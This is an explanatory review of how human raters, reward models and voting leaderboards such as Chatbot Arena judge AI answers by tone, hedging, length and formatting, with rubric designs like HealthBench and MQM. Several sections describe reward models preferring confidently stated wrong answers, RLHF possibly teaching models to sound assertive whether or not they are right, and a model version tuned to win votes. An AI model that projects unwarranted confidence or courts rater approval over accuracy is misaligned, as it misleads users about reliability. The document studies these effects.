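| | Unsure | Baseline | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect, according to crowdworkers | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
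| Factually incorrect, according to the researchers | 12.5% | 20.3% | 24.6% |
| Misrepresents the request, according to crowdworkers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Misrepresents the request, according to the researchers | 14.6% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Largest share of factual errors that crowdworkers can have caught | 57% | 21% | 9% |

Crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in unsure answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Even if every answer the crowdworkers flagged really was wrong, they missed at least nine in ten of the factual errors in assertive answers, assuming the researchers' sample was typical.

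Raters missed most errors in the baseline too, partly because an answer counted as wrong only if most of its raters flagged it, with ties counting as half. If each of four raters independently caught 20% of the errors, this rule would register only about 10%.

If we treat the answers as independent, the difference between the error rates crowdworkers reported for unsure and assertive answers is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but either version's difference from the baseline could be (p ≈ 0.2). The researchers found factual errors in about 6 of 48 unsure answers, 12 of 59 baseline answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, and even the largest of these gaps is not significant (p ≈ 0.10). So the experiment is good evidence that crowdworkers reported more errors in unsure text than in assertive text, but it gives no sign that unsure text contained more. It is much weaker evidence that assertive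 models make more mistakes.

Crowdworkers also underestimated repetition in assertive answers, finding it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Raters can notice a repeated phrase without looking anything up, so if they had only used tone as a substitute for checking facts, they should have caught more of the repetition. A favorable general impression of the answers explains this better, though the researchers' figure comes from only six answers.

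Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to make answers seem more factual as well, but crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual error for simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%).

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Hosking and colleagues did the expert annotation themselves. They knew what they hoped to find and could tell from an answer's tone which version it probably was, so they may have checked assertive answers more closely. They acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

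The versions also differed in content. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, the unsure version of Cohere's larger model said it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. It added that distilling the mixture removes the alcohol and leaves the flavors, which would make the gin non-alcoholic. A crowdworker would have been right to flag this answer, whatever its tone. Unsure answers were generally shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

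The unsure instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But if the models mostly refused questions they would have got wrong, the remaining unsure answers were to easier questions. This would help explain why the researchers found a low error rate in the unsure answers, but not why the crowdworkers found a high one.

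### What training on raters' preferences does to tone

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, this process could teach the language model to answer assertively whether or not it is right.

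In the Cohere study, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so one rater's mood can't have produced the correlation. However, the assertiveness question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and good answers tend to be persuasive. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive.

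They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models also differ in size and training data, among other things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. But it does show that an answer can score well without sounding very assertive.

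In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined data that developers use to train reward models. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strong expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore seem to have penalized hedges without rewarding extra certainty. But hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, since people and models hedge more when they know less.

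The same researchers then had a reward model trained on such data score only the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. None of the openings named a city, so the scores reflected the wording alone. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86.

Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how an unbiased reward model should rank answers, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. All the models it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. A correction reduced the bias in every model.

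### Whether the effect persists

There seems to be no published replication of the Cohere experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The five models it used are much less capable than today's, which make different and probably subtler mistakes. But the bias is in the raters, and people's reactions to tone won't necessarily change as models improve.

Recent models rarely sound unsure unless someone tells them to. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 chose puzzle pieces based on a partner's descriptions. All three gave generic hedges on under 1% of turns, although even GPT-5.5 chose the wrong piece about a third of the time when it worked from images. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also describes models as favoring decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

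Poelitz and colleagues also tested how people react to an unsure tone. Each of 210 participants read recorded conversations in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece, and judged how likely the piece was to be the right one. One group could see the board, but the other four could not. One of these four read the original message, which was often vague, and another read it with a precise description of the piece. For the last two groups, the researchers kept the description and added a hedge to some of these messages. One group saw hedges only on wrong choices, which requires knowing the right answer. The other saw them where GPT-4.1's estimates were spread over many pieces, so some correct choices were hedged too.

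The table gives the share of choices that the four groups that could not see the board would have accepted. The last two columns give estimates of sensitivity and threshold based on the averages, counting any response other than acceptance as flagging an error.

| Message | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | +0.79 |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | +0.49 |
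| Hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | +0.14 |
| Hedges based on the model's estimates | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | +0.13 |

Both kinds of hedging made participants about equally ready to object, but only the well-placed hedges seem to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants may have done worse at this with poorly placed hedges than with the description alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14 for their decisions and 0.09 for their ratings).

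When correct choices received a hedge, their average rated likelihood of being right fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100. The description and the choice stayed the same, so this is close to a matched pair, which the Cohere experiment lacked. Only 13 correct choices received a hedge, and Poelitz and colleagues report the comparison without a significance test. Still, the effect is in the same direction as the Cohere result: people in 2026 rated correct work lower because it sounded unsure.

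Not every sign of uncertainty has this effect. Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a pre-registered experiment with 404 people for *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). According to the abstract, expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, made participants rely less on wrong answers to medical questions and answer more accurately themselves. Kellij and Kerstholt, describing the results in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, write that impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" did not seem to lower confidence in the system.

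Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a video of a chatbot helping a first responder in an emergency. Some were told beforehand that it was about 75% reliable, some also saw color-coded certainty in its answers, and the rest were told nothing about its reliability. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who were told nothing guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable, so the others learned little from the 75% figure that they wouldn't have assumed.

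Their averages also show a possible small effect on perceived intelligence, which is close to perceived competence. The chatbot scored 3.74 out of 5 among people without reliability information and about 3.57 among the rest, a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap this large would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.005). The evidence is still weak because the study had several scales and nobody predicted this difference.

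*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports another null result. It compared a baseline with displays of uncertainty at three levels of detail, and average confidence in the model's answers stayed between 3.44 and 3.62 out of 5. The clearest effects on perceived accuracy come from wording, perhaps because "I'm not sure" changes how the speaker sounds, while a percentage or colored label is a separate piece of information.

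### When a hedge is information

A rater who lowers an answer's accuracy score because of a hedge isn't necessarily biased. If the system hedges more often when it is wrong, a hedge is evidence of error, and a rater who can't check the answer should use that evidence. Insults and most typos are different because they aren't meant to convey whether a claim is true.

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to show how useful hedges can be. Participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and answers from an AI agent called Marvin, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. When Marvin sounded sure only of correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin also gave a few wrong answers confidently in the early rounds. Participants decided correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% later,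 although Marvin's wording had become reliable by then.

A separate group saw only the beginnings of answers. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on ones like "I'm certain it's", and looked up about 90% of hedged answers. People seem to hear a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that never hedges sounds certain to them.

Real models' hedges are far less informative than Marvin's. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong piece about 64% of the time overall and 69% when it hedged based on its own estimates. Such a hedge should lower a rater's estimate of correctness by about five percentage points, but participants lowered theirs by about 14 on average. They could not know how weak a signal the hedge was, and probably treated it like a person's doubt.

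In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), users overestimated the accuracy of models' default explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident, even when those explanations were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the models' internal confidence, users judged accuracy better and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

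A hedge can also match a model's confidence and still be a poor indicator of whether the claim is true. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) calls a response faithful if there is little gap, on average, between how decisively it states each claim and how confident the model is in it. The paper measures confidence by sampling many responses and counting how many don't contradict the claim. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is fully confident by this measure, so stating the date without a hedge would be faithful.

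How a rater should treat a hedge therefore depends on what the rating form asks. If the chatbot replies, "I think 2100 isn't a leap year," a rater who has looked up the rule should give it full marks for correctness. If the form asks how useful the answer is, the rater could reasonably deduct a little for needless doubt. "I think 2100 is a leap year" is wrong, but it misleads users less than "2100 is definitely a leap year", so it deserves a higher score for usefulness.

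Hedges can also reflect custom or politeness. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted models to say how sure they were while answering multiple-choice questions in five languages. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones, although its accuracy was similar (77% and 81%). Bilingual participants seem to have allowed for this, since they relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A rater who read literal translations of the Japanese answers would probably mistake much of this politeness for doubt.

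## Votes on language models: separating tone and layout from content

Visitors to the voting site Chatbot Arena choose between two answers or call a tie, whereas the Cohere raters marked errors. The site hides the models' names until the vote. It opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. By April 2025, the company behind it, then called LMArena, had counted more than three million votes on over 400 models.

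### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams and online gamers. It gives each model a strength, β, and predicts the outcome of a vote from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

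The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so Arena fixes one model's score and places the others relative to it. On the usual chess-style scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

A model's rating reflects everything that wins it votes, so a model that reasons well can end up with the same rating as one that writes charmingly.

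### Adding length and layout to the formula

LMSYS, the research organization that ran the site at the time, tried to separate these qualities in August 2024. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds the style differences between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the answers in one feature, and each γ is the coefficient that shows how much the feature matters. The features were length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, z starts from this fraction:

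(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

The coefficient for length was 0.249. Suppose two equally strong models write answers of 650 and 350 tokens. The difference in length divided by the total is 300 / 1,000, or 0.3. LMSYS then normalized this fraction, presumably by dividing it by the standard deviation across all votes. If that standard deviation is also 0.3 (an invented figure), the normalized value z is 1, and the longer answer wins with a probability of σ(0.249), or 56%. Its extra length has the same effect as a lead of about 43 rating points. With answers of 800 and 200 tokens, z is 2 and the probability rises to 62%.

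Layout mattered much less than length. The next largest coefficient was 0.031, for lists. At that value, a difference of one standard deviation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 50.8%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so the higher figure partly reflected length. The coefficient for length could likewise reflect a quality that nobody measured, such as a fuller explanation.

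The table shows how some models' ranks changed after LMSYS controlled for length and layout. Models could share a rank if their scores were too close to separate.

| Model | Overall rank: before, after | Rank on hard prompts: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6, 6 | 4, 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
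| Grok-2 mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

Before the adjustment for style, two small models were level with much larger ones, apparently in part because they wrote long or heavily formatted answers. The leader kept its place after the adjustment, so style didn't explain the whole ranking. These models are now obsolete.

### Adding emoji and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method by counting emoji and using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five classes. "Neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or frustrated, and "very negative" included anger and sarcasm.

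| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025, all features | April 2025, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 | 0.026 |
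| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 | 0.042 |

With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone, so voters may like the enthusiasm that accompanies emoji more than the emoji themselves. The gaps between tones were wider when Chen and colleagues left length and layout out of the regression, which suggests that cheerful answers also tended to be longer or better formatted.

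The tone coefficients look tiny, but their size is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't explain in the post how they scaled the tones. If each tone entered the regression as a yes or no, a very positive answer would beat a negative one from an equally strong model only about 52% of the time. If they divided by the standard deviation, as LMSYS presumably did for length, the coefficient of a rare tone would understate its effect. For a tone that appears in 2% of answers, the full effect would be about five times the coefficient.

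### What the votes say about a negative tone

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another, without adjusting for the strength of the models.

| Tone of answer | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
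| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Mildly negative answers lost to every other kind. Positive answers also beat neutral ones, although a calm, factual answer breaks no rule of politeness. This fits the finding that people were more satisfied with the friendly version of NAVI.

Very negative answers did surprisingly well. Chen and colleagues suggest that many came from conversations in which the user had asked for abuse, such as by typing "Roast me". An insult is the conventional response to such a request, so a courteous refusal would break convention. Gemini labeled the tone without judging whether the user wanted it, so the near-zero coefficient is weak evidence about how raters judge unprovoked rudeness. Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers each class contained.

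Some negative answers may have lost because they were wrong. An older copy of the post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, includes a sample answer for each tone. In the negative sample, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot complains that the user didn't need to specify that Sally is a girl, then says she has seven sisters. The right answer is one. In the very negative sample, the chatbot correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense. A rater could easily vote against the first answer because of its error rather than its tone, but two samples can't show how tone and accuracy are related in general.

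### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 showed how much a developer could gain by tuning a model for voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the voting.

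In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Meta had described its entry as an "experimental chat version". In remarks that Willison (2025) posted on May 1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could reach the top. He said the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He thought many benchmarks of this kind were easy to game.

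Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released version of Maverick ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists it last of 13 models on a rival leaderboard with different voters in September 2025, and joint last after adjustment for style.

Style control would not have revealed the full difference between the two versions. The Decoder reports that style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still well above the released version's eventual rank. Either length and layout accounted for only a small part of what voters liked, or the experimental version also gave better answers. The ranks don't show which, because Meta changed the model itself and not just the wording of fixed answers.

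### Choosing the version that voters like best

Meta had other versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The paper argues that testing many versions and publishing only the best score gives a company an unfair advantage, because every score depends partly on luck and the highest of many tends to be a lucky one.

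To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.27). That supports their argument, since a company could publish only the higher score.

Arena replied that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that the two scores agree within their margins of error. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points or more, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

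The size of the advantage depends on how many votes each version has received. If 27 identical copies each had a standard error of 11 points, as the Aya copies roughly did, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 22 points too high on average. With four times as many votes, this would fall to about 11 points. Arena is right that new votes remove the luck, but they don't remove real differences in appeal. If one of the 27 versions is chattier and voters like chatty answers, it will keep its lead no matter how many people vote. Arena says it is good that testing helps companies find their best models, but "best" means the model that wins the most votes.

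### How Arena uses these controls now

Arena still adjusts its ratings for style. Arena's *FAQ* says the company uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because extra features are easy to add. The company has also published its leaderboard code, including the style adjustment, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the votes it releases.

The controls vary by leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search returned to the ordinary formula by default, because style had a different effect there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes collected during one-on-one chats, one for voters' preference for the answer on the left and one for the advantage models have when the earlier replies came from the same company.

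The regular adjustment does not seem to include tone. When LMArena released 140,000 conversations in 2025, it included the length and formatting counts needed for style control but no tone labels. LMArena's accompanying analysis, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time.

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of a model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the public release. It no longer relies only on preferences. A leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, also uses signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct the agent.

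### A vote is not a judgment of knowledge

None of these regressions can show whether an unfriendly tone makes a model seem less competent. A voter who picks a warm answer over an equally correct curt one may think the model that wrote it knows more, or may just find the answer nicer to read, and Arena records the same vote either way.

The Cohere raters were lenient toward assertive answers, so some votes plausibly rest on mistaken beliefs about accuracy. But "very positive" means enthusiastic, not assertive, and a calm answer can be very assertive. Arena could learn more by asking a sample of voters which answer they think is more accurate, as well as which they prefer. If a negative tone lowered a model's chances equally on both questions, voters would be marking it down for seeming less competent, not just for seeming impolite.

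### When a control removes real quality

Controlling for style can make a ranking less fair if the style is correlated with better answers. Suppose a model's answers are longer when it explains its reasoning, and these answers are more often correct. Voters prefer them for their content, but the regression has data only on their length, so it attributes the wins to length. It then lowers the score of every model that tends to write long answers, including those that do so because they explain things well.

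Suppose two models win equally often against each other, but one always writes answers that are one standard deviation longer. Based on the earlier coefficient, that model will score about 43 points below the other after style control. If half of the apparent effect of length came from useful explanations, about 22 of those points would be an undeserved penalty.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about tone, since positive answers may also be better. The friendly version of NAVI, for example, also gave more practical help, so controlling for friendliness in a regression could also remove some of the effect of that help.

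Scale AI's leaderboard is a likely case of over-correction. Its users choose between two answers during their own conversations, and they tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to fourth, while the version that reasons at length before it answers dropped from second to seventh. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The correction is fair if that impression is false. But the reasoning versions of Claude also did better on difficult questions, so some users probably preferred the slower answers because they were better, and the correction would then penalize the models for giving better answers.

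If voters reward flattery and nobody measures it, style control cannot remove its effect from the model's rating. A style-controlled rating can therefore be too high for one model, as well as too low for another.

An experiment could avoid both problems. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of features such as length. For tone, Arena could have someone write warm and cold versions of the same answer, keeping the facts the same, and show voters one of the two at random against the same opponent. Any difference in wins would come from the wording. Length is harder to vary this way, because adding a useful explanation to an answer also changes its content.

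## Rubrics that keep breaches of convention apart from substantive errors

A rubric can score accuracy and manner separately, but a rater who dislikes an answer's wording can still mark it down on both. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether separate scores help. For 40 general questions, they used GPT-4 to write answers with deliberate faults, such as false claims, spelling mistakes or the grammar of someone still learning English. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and a smaller group of experts then compared the answers in pairs.

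When asked for one overall verdict, crowdworkers rated answers with several major factual errors (1025 points on a chess-style scale) almost the same as correct answers with grammar mistakes (1015). Correct, well-written answers scored 1091. Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, which included tone. The table shows how many points answers with spelling and grammar mistakes lost under accuracy and language, although they contained no factual errors.

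| Judges | Spelling mistakes: accuracy, language | Grammar mistakes: accuracy, language |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | −28, −32 | −41, −45 |
| Experts | −59, −70 | −104, −117 |
| GPT-4 | −61, −364 | −182, −855 |

Crowdworkers and experts took off almost as many points for accuracy as for language, so asking about the two separately did little to keep their judgments apart. GPT-4 took off most of its points for language, but it lowered its accuracy scores too. Factual errors also lowered its language scores, which were 420 points lower for answers with major factual errors than for correct answers, even though Wu and Aji asked about each quality in a separate query.

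These figures probably overstate the leakage, because the answers were not matched pairs. One ungrammatical sample advises people to "connect with others so express your feelings", and a reader could reasonably be unsure what that means. A sample with major errors recommends "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga, which GPT-4 may have judged incoherent as well as false. The experts also compared only 200 pairs, so their figures are imprecise.

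Researchers sometimes use the correlation between two scores to check whether raters' judgment of one quality affected their score for the other. *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.58 between fluency and adequacy (whether a text keeps the intended meaning) in its main survey, and treats this as a sign that annotators could judge the two separately. But a correlation can't establish whether they did, because systems that write clumsily may also lose more of the meaning, which would produce a high correlation even with perfect raters.

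### HealthBench: tone as part of communication

OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, released in 2025, uses much more specific criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, which *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. It describes good communication as clear, well structured and suitably technical for the user. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) instead summarizes the same axis as whether the tone suits the audience. A rude but clear answer would pass under the first description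 but might fail under the second. In practice, an answer loses points for rudeness only if one of the criteria for that conversation covers it.

Hedging comes under accuracy, because that axis includes signaling uncertainty when the evidence is unclear.

Criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, and the score for a conversation is:

score = points for criteria met / sum of all positive points

The result can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a user asks about a hemophilia patient who keeps bleeding despite treatment. The criteria give 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. They subtract 10 if the response never tells the user to call for help. The assistant only mentioned fluids, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, which becomes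 0.

If the assistant had waited until its fifth sentence to tell the user to call for help, it would have avoided the penalty and scored 7 / 25, or 0.28. If it had done so in its first sentence, it would have scored 17 / 25, or 0.68. The difference is defensible, even though sentence order looks like a matter of style, because a user in an emergency may not read as far as the fifth sentence.

The rubric also counts the missing advice twice, once as 10 points not earned and once as a 10-point penalty. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) doesn't allow two criteria in its rubric to penalize the same error. That rule also matters for tone, because a response can lose more points for a single insult than for a factual error if respect and professionalism are separate criteria.

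HealthBench reports scores for each axis, but its overall score combines them. Manner probably has a modest effect on that total. *Position* (2026) classified 150 of 1,135 criteria from a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, as non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for context. That is 13% of the criteria, but not necessarily 13% of the points.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics: marking each error

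Translation evaluators often use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters highlight each error in the text, then give it a category and a severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to judge translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. Their main categories were accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (such as the format of dates).

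The framework puts tone mostly under fluency, which includes register. *Human Evaluation of English–Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) gives inappropriately informal pronouns as an example of a register error. Addressing a stranger as *du* instead of *Sie* in a German business letter would be such an error. The framework has no general rule against rudeness, since a good translation of an insulting letter should presumably still be insulting.

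Raters judge an error's severity separately from its category. The penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, whether the error concerns meaning or style. Most minor punctuation errors carry a penalty of only 0.1 points, but Freitag and colleagues count a missing comma as major if it changes the meaning, as it would in "Let's eat, grandma". In the German translations, raters called 24% of accuracy errors major, compared with 5% of register errors and 2% of fluency errors overall.

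Freitag and colleagues compared ratings of several translations, including a human one that linguists had reworded as much as possible with unusual synonyms and sentence structures. In the original competition, this version came last of ten. Professional translators who marked errors put it third, behind two ordinary human translations and ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that having to point to an error stops raters from penalizing a translation merely because it isn't literal. But professionals who gave only an overall score from 0 to 6 also put it third, so the raters' expertise may have mattered more than the method.

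The boundary between categories still depends on the rater. One translator recorded about a third less accuracy error than average but used the awkward-style label more often. One rater may therefore have marked some phrases as mistranslations that another marked as clumsy wording. Researchers who use the data also choose how to group the categories. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) groups inappropriate terminology with fluency errors, although a wrong medical term can mislead a reader.

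Marking errors seems compatible with fairly independent scores. In *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), which used a similar method for Korean, the correlation was 0.29 between accuracy and fluency and 0.10 between accuracy and style. The first figure may overstate leakage, because the guidelines counted untranslated text under both accuracy and fluency.

### A 2026 benchmark with pass-or-fail criteria

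*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday and professional questions, has 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 20 per task. Factual accuracy is a separate dimension, and experts check the factual requirements against authoritative sources beforehand. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document, so raters have less need to rely on a general impression when applying them.

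The guidelines prioritize objective criteria and limit unavoidable subjective preferences to optional aspects. Tone would presumably count as optional. This keeps raters' tastes from affecting factual scores, but it would be wrong for a task in which tone is essential, such as writing a letter of apology.

A judge given pass-or-fail criteria may not apply each one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of the criteria. An AI judge should have reversed its verdicts, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with one model and 32.2% with another. The judge may have relied on its general impression of each answer. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked a selection by hand.

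This test changed the criteria rather than the answers, so it can't show whether a rude tone lowers an answer's accuracy score. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) describes a more suitable way to test AI judges, by damaging one quality of a text and seeing which scores change. For HealthBench, that would mean adding an insult to a correct answer and checking whether only the communication score falls. No such test of HealthBench seems to have appeared.

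### A rule for deciding which score a breach affects

Separate scores help only if raters know which score each fault should affect. The following rule sorts breaches of convention into three classes by their consequences. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to disinfect a bathroom floor, or asks it to write a condolence letter.

| Class | Example | Score it should lower |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | "Diluted bleach. Window open. Never add ammonia, it makes toxic gas." | Manner |
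| Changes what the user learns | "Some people prefer not to mix bleach with ammonia." | Content and competence |
| Is itself the failure | A condolence letter that reads like a sales email | The task and competence |

The curt answer about bleach is complete, so it should lose no points for content or competence. The gentler sentence about ammonia contains no false statement, but it presents a danger as a matter of taste. Omitting the warning would have a similar effect. In the condolence letter, register is part of what the user asked for, so a letter can get every name and date right and still be bad.

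A rater can apply the rule by first checking whether the task required particular phrasing or a level of politeness that the answer lacks. If so, the answer has failed part of the task. If not, the rater can check whether the wording would leave a reader with less information or a false belief. If it would, the fault is one of content, and otherwise it is only one of form.

The same kind of mistake can be a breach of convention in one case and a substantive error in another. Writing "endding" for "ending" is harmless, but writing "hypotension" for "hypertension" gives a patient the opposite of the correct information. A rubric therefore shouldn't treat every spelling mistake as a matter of form or every lapse in tone as a matter of style. In the NAVI experiment, the direct chatbot's curtness was harmless when the chatbot left out only pleasantries, but not when it left out a clue that users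 needed.

Some rubrics contain parts of this three-way division, though *LifeSearch* and HealthBench don't use it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model take the role of a linguist and write criteria. The instructions give a weight of 3 to a communication failure that causes misunderstanding or wrong action, and 1 to a minor improvement in style.

Breaches of convention are hardest to tell apart from substantive errors when raters disagree about who the reader is. If an answer leaves emergency advice until the fifth sentence, a careful reader would find it, but a panicking one might not. The rubric should therefore specify the reader. Developers can also test doubtful cases by showing the answer to users and asking what they would do next.

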